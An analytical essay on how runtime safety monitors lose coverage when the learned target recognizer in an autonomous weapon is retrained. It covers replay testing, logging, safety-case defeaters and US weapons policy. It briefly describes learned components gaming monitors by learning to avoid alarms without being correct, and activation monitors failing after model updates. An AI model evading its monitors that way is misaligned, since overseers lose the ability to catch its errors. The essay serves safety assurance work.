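Popov and Strigini (2010), in *Assessing asymmetric fault-tolerant software*, discuss a program that calculates sines and a checker that, among other things, rejects any result above 1. Suppose a bug makes the program return 1.3 for some inputs. The checker catches every error, so its coverage is 100%. The programmers fix this bug but introduce another, and the program now returns 0.5 where the right answer is 0.8. The checker accepts every wrong result, so its coverage falls to zero, although nobody changed the checker. Popov and Strigini conclude that a checker's coverage can be defined only for a particular component's errors.

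The same can happen in the dust example. If the monitor works from its own input, its verdict on a given encounter stays the same, and retraining changes the number of joint failures by

(new false calls × share of these the monitor misses) − (removed false calls × share of these the monitor missed)

Suppose the monitor misses 1% of the recognizer's false target calls in clear air and 41% of those in dust. Retraining removes 36 of the 45 false calls in clear air but adds 20 to the 155 in dust, so the total falls from 200 to 184. Joint failures, the false calls that the monitor also misses, still rise from 64 to about 72, because the new calls in dust add 8.2 and the removed calls in clear air subtract only 0.36. At these rates, one new false call in dust offsets the removal of 41 in clear air. Coverage falls from 68% to 61%, and someone who still assumed 68% would expect 59 joint failures.

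Popov and Strigini note that improving a component is only guaranteed to help the whole system if the change adds no new failures. Developers can't normally promise this when they retrain a network, because retraining adjusts values throughout it. Updated image classifiers are known to have *negative flips*, cases that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong. According to *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025), some are high-confidence errors.

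### Five versions of a simulated driver

In *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022) showed the effect with a learned component. They trained a neural network to drive a car in CARLA, an open-source simulator, and saved it at five stages of training. The monitor was a conventional program with its own lidar. It compared two consecutive scans to estimate how fast the car was approaching an object, and braked if the remaining distance was too short.

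Each version drove 2,400 scenarios: 150 trips, each run at four levels of traffic with four random seeds. The car first drove without the monitor until it crashed or arrived. The team then replayed the run with the monitor on, but let the monitor brake only in the last two seconds before the crash. Otherwise an early false alarm could have slowed the car so that it never met the hazard. Coverage was the share of crashes that the monitor prevented.

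The table compares stage 2 with stage 5, the two best versions without the monitor:

| Traffic | Crashes per km without monitor | Coverage | Crashes per km with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 0.50 → 0.29 | 0.76 → 0.57 | 0.120 → 0.125 |
| Twice the pedestrians | 0.48 → 0.32 | 0.73 → 0.54 | 0.130 → 0.147 |
| Twice the vehicles | 0.69 → 0.51 | 0.75 → 0.60 | 0.1725 → 0.204 |
| Twice as many of both | 0.74 → 0.55 | 0.74 → 0.60 | 0.192 → 0.220 |

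In traffic with twice as many vehicles, the extra training cut crashes without the monitor by 26%, but crashes with the monitor rose by 18%. Crashes that the monitor could prevent fell by 41%, while those it couldn't prevent became more common. Averaged over all traffic levels, the stage 5 car with its monitor crashed 0.174 times per kilometre. Estimating this rate from the stage 2 coverage would have given 0.107, which is 39% too low.

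The monitor still made every version safer. With the monitor, stage 5 also crashed less than stage 1 at every traffic level, so training was worthwhile overall. But the monitor's lidar was separate from the network's sensors, so giving the monitor its own sensor doesn't prevent the problem.

Terrosi and colleagues offer their results as proof that the effect exists, but say they can't tell whether it is common. Their car was immature, and even the stage 5 version crashed roughly once every two or three kilometres without the monitor. In their set-up, the monitor could also prevent crashes but never cause them. They conclude that developers need to reassess the learned component and the monitor together whenever the learned component changes.

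### Evidence since 2022

Nobody seems to have published a direct replication, with a car or with a target recognizer. The closest later evidence comes from language models. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 models solve problems and judge one another's answers. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, rejected 68% of the wrong mathematics answers from Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those from the stronger Qwen3-32B. That judge and Qwen3-32B belong to the same family, which may explain part of the gap, but nearly all the judges showed the same pattern.

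The comparison used only problems that every model had got wrong at least once, so the stronger models weren't simply failing on harder problems. Weak models often contradicted themselves, while strong models tended to reason consistently from an early mistake, which made the wrong answer look sound.

A better model can still be worth having. In one comparison, Gemma2-27B led the smaller Gemma2-9B by 10.3 percentage points before GPT-4o filtered their answers and by 2.5 points afterwards. GPT-4o was worse at filtering out the larger model's errors, which removed most of that model's lead but, unlike in the car experiment, didn't reverse it.

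A monitor based on the recognizer's confidence may even improve along with the recognizer. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) found that more expressive image classifiers came closer to ranking all their right answers above their wrong ones.

### When the monitor reads the recognizer's internal values

Retraining also changes a network's internal values, so a monitor that reads them can start missing errors it used to catch. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained simple monitors on the internal values of two language models, then updated the models but not the monitors. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, fine-tuning lowered the monitors' scores by at least 0.05 in 43% to 54% of cases, depending on the method. Quantization, which stores a network's numbers less precisely so that the network can run on smaller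 hardware, did so in only 1% to 3%.

The information the monitors needed had usually survived in a different form. Duan repaired all 111 damaged monitors in a follow-up test by realigning the new internal values with the old ones, without new labels. A weapon's developers could try the same repair, but they would still need a joint test. Even if realignment restores the monitor's old abilities, the new recognizer may make errors that the monitor could never catch.

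Changing the type of network can be worse. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) took monitors that detect harmful changes in language models and tested them on models they weren't calibrated on. The monitors worked well on one new model, but on another they missed 34.5% to 100% of the cases they should have flagged, depending on the type of monitor.

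One alternative is to let the monitor keep learning. *Streaming Failure Forecasting* (Jadhav, Beriwala and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 434 recorded runs of real robot arms. On the same scale from guessing to perfect, a fixed monitor scored 0.62 on its original task and 0.54 after a switch to a new task and model version. A monitor that adjusted its last layer after each run, based on whether the run succeeded, scored 0.66 after the switch. But a weapon often gets no reliable report of what it hit, and a monitor that changes after every engagement soon differs from the one testers approved.

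### Changes that should trigger a joint retest

| Change | Why the old result may no longer hold | What to test |
|---|---|---|
| New recognizer weights | The recognizer makes different errors | Full joint test |
| Quantized copy of the same network | Borderline calls may change | Replay everything; full test if new false calls appear |
| New sensor, window or airframe | The images differ, or the weapon needs longer to turn away | New recordings and flights with the new hardware |
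| New theatre or season | Conditions are new or occur in different proportions | Reweight tested conditions; record untested ones |
| New target list | Protected objects may resemble the added target | Full joint test, including lookalikes |
| New threshold in either component | Different calls get through | Recalculate from logged scores, then confirm on fresh recordings |

Hardware belongs on the list even if it has nothing to do with recognition. In *Keeping Shielded Data-Driven Controllers Safe Under System Evolution via Model Consistency*, Stolz, Lüntzel and colleagues (2026) simulated a vehicle steering among ten obstacles, with a safety layer that overrode dangerous commands. When the vehicle became heavier or its brakes weaker than the safety layer was built for, it hit obstacles. Updating the safety layer to match the changed vehicle eliminated the collisions. In a weapon, a heavier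 warhead could make the monitor's last chance to abort come earlier than its software is programmed for.

Adding to the target list requires particular care because negative flips are most likely when a classifier gains new classes. If the army adds a military bus to the list, the recognizer may well start mistaking civilian buses for targets.

When testers average the coverage figures for a new theatre, the correct weight for each condition is its share of the false target calls. Those shares change with both the theatre and the recognizer. Popov and Strigini warn against weighting by how common each condition is. In the dust example, that gives the same misleading 95% as multiplying the overall error rates, instead of the true 68%.

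### What to replay

Testers can run every new version on the same vehicles by using recorded encounters, which makes frequent retests practical. They should first replay the old version and check that it reproduces its logged outputs. Jadhav and colleagues did this for their robot arms and kept only tasks where the replayed movements matched the recorded ones to within a median of 2°.

The archive must include encounters that the old recognizer got right. *Targeting Negative Flips in Active Learning using Validation Sets* (2024) defines the negative flip rate as

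(number of cases the old model got right and the new one gets wrong) / (number of all cases)

If the archive contains only the old recognizer's errors, this rate is always zero and no new version can look worse. For the weapon, testers should list every protected object that the new recognizer labels as a target and the old one did not, then count how many of these errors the monitor stops. In the retraining example there are 20 such errors, and the monitor misses about eight. They would not show in the recognizer's overall score, which improved by 16.

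The residual hazard is the most important of the measures proposed by Guerin and colleagues to track when the recognizer changes. In the example, the safety gain falls from 1.36% to 1.12% of encounters, which could mean only that the monitor has fewer errors to stop. But the residual hazard rises from 0.64% to 0.72%, so the new recognizer and monitor are together more dangerous than the old pair.

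Replay stops being realistic once the new version would have flown differently. If it would have turned towards another object, the remaining images no longer show what its camera would have recorded.

A better recognizer makes fewer errors per encounter, so the archive may not contain enough of them for the sample sizes in "Testing the monitor independently". Testers might then damage the network to produce more errors, or use another recognizer's errors. Popov and Strigini caution that a monitor's success against artificial faults may be unrelated to its success against real ones. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) also requires testing a checker on the errors of the model it checks.

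### What to log in service

A log that records only alarms is not enough, because a missed inhibition raises no alarm. For each encounter, including those where the recognizer found no target, the weapon should record:

- the sensor data from before the recognizer and the monitor process them
- the recognizer's label and raw scores, and the monitor's score and decision
- the software versions, thresholds and sensor states
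- the time, place and weather

Someone then has to add what the object really was and how they established it.

An attack usually destroys the recorder along with the weapon. Unless the weapon transmits its data before impact, the log will keep many of the calls the monitor blocked and lose those it passed. If the data link can't carry everything, a random sample of passed calls should take priority, since any calls the monitor should have blocked but didn't are among them.

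### Training the recognizer on the monitor's alarms

Each correct alarm identifies an image that the recognizer got wrong, so these images are attractive as training data. *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2024) did something similar with a network that steers a taxiing aircraft. Retraining on failure images like those used for its failure detector made the network safer and better at the task.

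Terrosi and colleagues leave open whether training on alarms would reduce coverage further, but there is a simple reason to suspect it would. In the original dust example, the monitor stops 136 of the 200 false target calls and misses 64. If retraining on the 136 removes half of them and leaves the 64 untouched, coverage falls from 68% to 52%. The weapon is no more dangerous than before, but an engineer who still assumed 68% coverage would expect 42 joint failures when there are still 64. The outcome could be better if what the recognizer learns from the blocked buses helps it with the ones the monitor missed.

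Rewarding the recognizer for avoiding alarms is riskier, because the recognizer could learn to avoid them without labelling the object correctly. *Odds Law* (2026) argues on theoretical grounds that a checker's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones can collapse under this kind of training. A monitor that reads the recognizer's internal values seems especially vulnerable, since training can change those values directly.

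Developers can more safely treat an alarm as a sign of a gap in the training data. If the monitor keeps blocking buses in dust, they can collect new images of many vehicles in dust, whether or not the monitor would block them. They should also keep some of the alarm recordings out of training and save them for the next joint test.

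## Judging a safety case that relies on the monitor

A reviewer who didn't build the weapon has to decide whether it is safe enough to use. The developers give the reviewer a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the weapon is safe enough for a stated use. If the argument relies on the monitor, the reviewer has to judge how much the monitor reduces the risk to protected objects.

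### Claims, evidence and defeaters

Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) wrote a set of safety case templates for Dstl, the British Ministry of Defence's research laboratory. A case built from them consists of claims, evidence, and arguments that connect the two. The template for a system with a monitor has three main claims. For the weapon, these are that the recognizer makes few enough false target calls, that the monitor detects enough of them, and that the weapon then holds fire in time.

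A *side claim* has to justify the step from these three claims to the conclusion that the whole weapon is safe. The team admits that the template's layout is unremarkable. The important reasoning is in the side claim, where developers would multiply the recognizer's error rate by the monitor's. Outlines of safety cases often omit side claims to save space, so the reviewer may have to ask for this one.

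A *defeater* is a reason the argument might fail. A rebutting defeater is a reason to believe that a claim is false, such as a log full of missed inhibitions. An undercutting defeater is only a reason to doubt the claim, such as test images that came from the same trips as the training images. The templates include a table of defeaters for monitors, drawn from workshops with safety experts. Several apply directly to the weapon:

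| Defeater | Example in the weapon | Suggested remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Too little diversity or independence between sensor and guard | Dust in front of a shared camera | A different type of input, a separate computer, or an explicit allowance for dependence |
| The monitor goes out of date as the sensor or environment changes | Retraining gives the recognizer new errors that the monitor misses | A separate part of the case that covers changes |
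| The guard has known false negatives | Missed inhibitions in the test log | A better guard, or more tests to learn its limits |
| Tests don't cover all the conditions the guard must handle | Tests in clear air and thick dust, but none in thin dust | More tests |
| The guard is too slow | The block arrives after the weapon can no longer turn away | A simpler guard |

("Sensor" here includes the learned component, and the "guard" is the part of the monitor that detects trouble.)

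The remedies for the first defeater are weaker than they look. According to Bloomfield and colleagues, a different type of input gives only "some defence". Allowing for dependence means lowering confidence in the claim, but how to calculate the reduction is still a research question. In many cases, reviewers simply judge whether a doubt is still significant.

The template also doesn't quite fit a learned monitor. Its example uses machine learning in the sensor but not in the guards, because the guards need more assurance than the component they check, and learning might make them impossible to verify. For a guard that uses learning, one suggestion is to argue that it is reliable instead of arguing that it is correct. The developers of a learned monitor therefore have to rely on measured failure rates.

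### What the rules require

In the United States, the main policy is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires rigorous verification, realistic tests against an adaptive adversary, and a design that minimizes the probability and consequences of failures. If a weapon can't complete an engagement within the intended time, area and other limits, it must end the engagement or get further input from an operator. The directive does not require a learned function and its monitor to be independent.

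A weapon that searches an area for any military truck counts as autonomous under the directive, because a general class of target is too broad for the semi-autonomous category. Three senior officials must approve such a weapon before formal development and again before fielding, unless an exception or waiver applies. Among other things, they check that its design and planned use account for risks to non-targets.

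The directive's definition of "failure" includes the dust example because it covers any inability to perform as intended, including in unanticipated situations on the battlefield. Realistic tests of the whole weapon would also expose some joint failures, even if no one had looked for shared causes. But a recognizer and a monitor that use the same image could still pass if the tests included too little dust.

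The rule on changes has a similar gap. After the first operational tests, any change to the system must undergo suitable testing to ensure that "critical safety features have not been degraded". If the developers retrain only the recognizer, the monitor, when tested alone, will still pass all its old tests, even if it misses more of the new recognizer's errors. A reviewer should read the rule as requiring a test of the recognizer and monitor together.

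In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update to the directive within 90 days, followed by annual reviews. The update was still pending in July, when Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* discussed what it should clarify. No new text seems to be public as of early December, so the reviewer should confirm which version applies. The memorandum calls for AI systems to be robust, which it defines as maintaining performance in varied circumstances, including outside the intended operating conditions. A monitor that works only in the recognizer's validated conditions would hardly help a system meet that definition.

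A defense bill that a Senate committee approved in June would write the directive's review process into law, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). It would also require fail-safe mechanisms for manual control, records of target selection data and logic, and a central repository of failures and near misses. Those records could help a reviewer count the cases where a recognizer and its monitor failed together, but the provisions the article describes don't require the two to be independent. The reviewer would have to check whether the bill passed and in what form.

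The directive relies on MIL-STD-882E for system safety. The original edition, the Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), describes itself as a "generic method" for identifying, classifying and mitigating hazards. GlobalSpec's *MIL-STD-882E Change 1* (2023) lists the September 2023 amendment as the current version. *Leveraging ISO 26262-2018 to Support MIL-STD-882E Compliance* (2025) finds that the standard gives little detail on which mitigation strategies suit which level of risk. A revision may follow, since 2024 slides from NDIA, an American defence industry association, mention 62 gaps and plans for a version F.

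ANSI's *MIL-STD-882E System Safety* makes only Sections 3 and 4 mandatory for a developer unless the contract names specific tasks. A claim that the weapon complies therefore doesn't show that anybody has looked for common causes. The reviewer should ask which tasks the contract names and whether any of them covered the recognizer and monitor as a pair.

Civil standards can be a useful model for setting the numbers in a safety case. *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (Burton, 2022) describes how ISO 21448, a standard for road vehicles, deals with systems that work as built but perform badly. The standard requires a numerical acceptance criterion for each safety goal and targets that tests can check. For the weapon, the criterion could be a maximum rate at which the recognizer and monitor fail together.

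Developers may also cite JSP 936, the British Ministry of Defence's policy on dependable AI, or civil documents such as ISO/IEC TR 5469 on AI and functional safety and ISO/PAS 8800 on AI in road vehicles. The reviewer should ask which clause covers separating a learned function from its monitor, whether that clause is a requirement or only advice, and what evidence shows that this weapon meets it.

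### How much credit a learned monitor deserves

The strictest position is to give the monitor no credit until somebody has shown that it fails independently of the recognizer. The argument for it is that the two average failure rates don't show how often both fail together. If the recognizer makes a false call in 2% of encounters and the monitor would miss such a call in 5% of encounters, both could fail in anywhere from 0 to 200 of every 10,000 encounters. A cautious reviewer would assume 200. The monitor could stay in the weapon, but the recognizer alone would have to become twenty times better to meet a limit of one failure in 1,000 encounters.

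But a test can narrow that range without showing independence. If the monitor has stopped 59 out of 59 false calls, it is unreasonable to assume that it stops none. Independence is also the wrong property to demand. The monitor in the dust example errs independently of the recognizer within the dust and still stops only 59% of the false calls there. A monitor that is strongest where the recognizer is weakest would not count as independent, even though it would be safer.

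The opposite position is to multiply the two failure rates. The best argument for it, as with Mobileye's sensor channels, is that only the separate rates are practical to test. Aircraft engineers also multiply failure rates once they have checked for common causes, so refusing to multiply can seem too cautious if a thorough search finds no cause of failure that the recognizer and monitor share.

The trouble is that a search can miss a shared cause, and a weak correlation is enough to spoil the result. With error rates of 2% and 5%, the formula for the joint failure rate becomes

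*J* = 0.001 + 0.0305*ρ*

A correlation of only 0.033 doubles the number of failures, and the correlation in the dust example is 0.18. Bloomfield and colleagues give a similar warning about combining sensors. If five sensors are each right 90% of the time and fail independently, a majority vote is right 99.1% of the time. If half of each sensor's errors instead come from a cause that defeats all five at once, the vote is right only about 95% of the time. The templates therefore call for evidence of independence or, more realistically, a limit on the dependence. Multiplying probabilities is still defensible when the monitor is a simple rule that may be free of faults, but not when the monitor is learned.

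A middle position gives the monitor partial credit, based on the share of this recognizer's false calls that the monitor stops in a joint test. That share already reflects any dependence between the two that occurred in the test. Burton likewise argues that knowing how well runtime checks stop a model's errors makes it easier to estimate the whole system's failure rate.

The best objection is that the credit may not extend to conditions missing from the test. Suppose the monitor stops 95% of false calls in the tested conditions, but a tenth of all false calls occur in conditions nobody tested, where it stops none. The joint failure rate is then

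0.02 × (0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 1) = 0.0029

That is 29 failures per 10,000 encounters instead of 10. Supporters of partial credit can reply that the reviewer should give the monitor credit only in the tested conditions and restrict the weapon to those conditions.

Giving the monitor partial credit seems the most defensible of the three positions, but the dispute hardly matters for a limit of one in 1,000, because testing the recognizer and monitor together can check that limit directly.

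### Judging one claim

Suppose the safety case contains this sentence: "The recognizer errs on 2%, the monitor misses 5%, so one encounter in 1,000 fails." The multiplication is correct, so the reviewer should first ask what the 5% is a percentage of.

| The 5% is a share of | What follows |
|---|---|
| This recognizer's false target calls | One failure in 1,000, with no need to assume independence |
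| All encounters with protected objects | Between 0 and 200 failures per 10,000 |
| Another recognizer's errors, or unusual images in a benchmark | At most 200 failures per 10,000, because the recognizer makes only 200 false calls |

Even the most favourable test result may rest on too few errors. Suppose the developers ran both components on 3,000 encounters, and the recognizer made 60 false calls, of which the monitor missed three. The measured joint failure rate is one in 1,000, but at 95% confidence the true rate could be as high as one in 390. To support a claim that the true rate is no higher than one in 1,000, a test with three joint failures would need about 7,750 encounters. The measured rate would then be about one in 2,600, so a pair whose true rate only just meets the limit has little chance of passing.

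Suppose instead that the developers tested the recognizer and the monitor separately, and that the 5% is a share of all encounters. The reviewer asks them to run both on the same recordings and report the results for each condition. The results match the dust example, with 64 joint failures per 10,000 encounters, or about one in 156. Before this test, the reviewer had only an undercutting defeater, which was that the two had been tested separately. The 64 joint failures are a rebutting defeater because they show that the claim is false.

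The 2% also depends on where the developers tested. As Burton explains, a measured failure rate gives every test input equal weight, while the real rate depends on how often each input occurs in use. Nobody knows those frequencies exactly, so the measured rate is only a proxy. If 30% of encounters are in dust instead of 10%, the recognizer errs on 5% of all encounters, and about 191 in 10,000, or one in 52, are joint failures.

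The reviewer also has to ask who chose one in 1,000 and why. At that rate, a weapon that passes 20 protected objects on each flight has about a 2% chance per flight of attacking one of them, which would mean about ten attacks over 500 flights. Directive 3000.09 calls for reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives" but sets no number, so somebody with the authority to accept those deaths has to set it.

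The reviewer can request the following evidence:

| Request | Answer that should sink the claim |
|---|---|
| Both components' outputs for every test encounter | "We only have the two average error rates." |
| False calls and misses in each condition | More joint failures than the limit allows in a condition where the weapon will operate |
| The list of shared dependencies, with a joint test for each serious one | The components share a camera, and nobody tested them together in dust |
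| The versions tested and the versions to be fielded | The developers have retrained the recognizer since the joint test |
| The time between a block and the last moment to turn away | Some blocks arrive too late, but the test counted them as successes |
| The origin of the test recordings | They come from the same trips as the training images |

Some of these answers leave open whether the weapon is safe. If the recognizer has changed, for example, a new joint test may still support the claim. Failures above the limit in a condition where the weapon will operate are more serious, because the developers have to improve the weapon or keep it out of that condition.

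### The claim that might survive

A narrower claim could cover only clear air. Burton expresses such a claim as a safety contract:

for every input *i*, *A*(*i*) ⇒ *G*(*i*, *M*(*i*))

Here *M*(*i*) is the system's output, which must satisfy the guarantee *G* whenever the assumptions *A* hold. For the weapon, *A* would include clear air, and *G* would be that it doesn't attack a protected object. No test can prove this for every input, so in practice the developers have to show that violations are rare enough.

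In clear air, the recognizer makes false calls in only 0.5% of encounters, so the monitor needs to stop just 80% of them to meet the limit of one in 1,000. If it stops 14 out of 14, that supports 80% coverage with 95% confidence. Those 14 errors would take about 2,800 encounters. A direct test of 3,000 encounters without a joint failure would also do, and this pair would have about an 86% chance of passing it. The surviving claim might read:

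"In clear air, in the tested area and season, with these versions of the recognizer and monitor, fewer than one encounter in 1,000 with a protected object ends in an attack, at 95% confidence."

The contract guarantees nothing in dust, because when *A* is false the formula is true whatever the weapon does. The developers therefore need a separate argument that the weapon will stay in clear air. With the example's figures, the limit holds only if no more than about 1.5% of encounters on supposedly clear flights happen in dust.

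A weather report can miss local dust, and the monitor is weakest in such dust. The weapon could therefore carry a separate instrument that measures dust along its line of sight and blocks the attack when the dust exceeds a fixed limit. The reviewer would then need evidence that this instrument works in both thin and thick dust.
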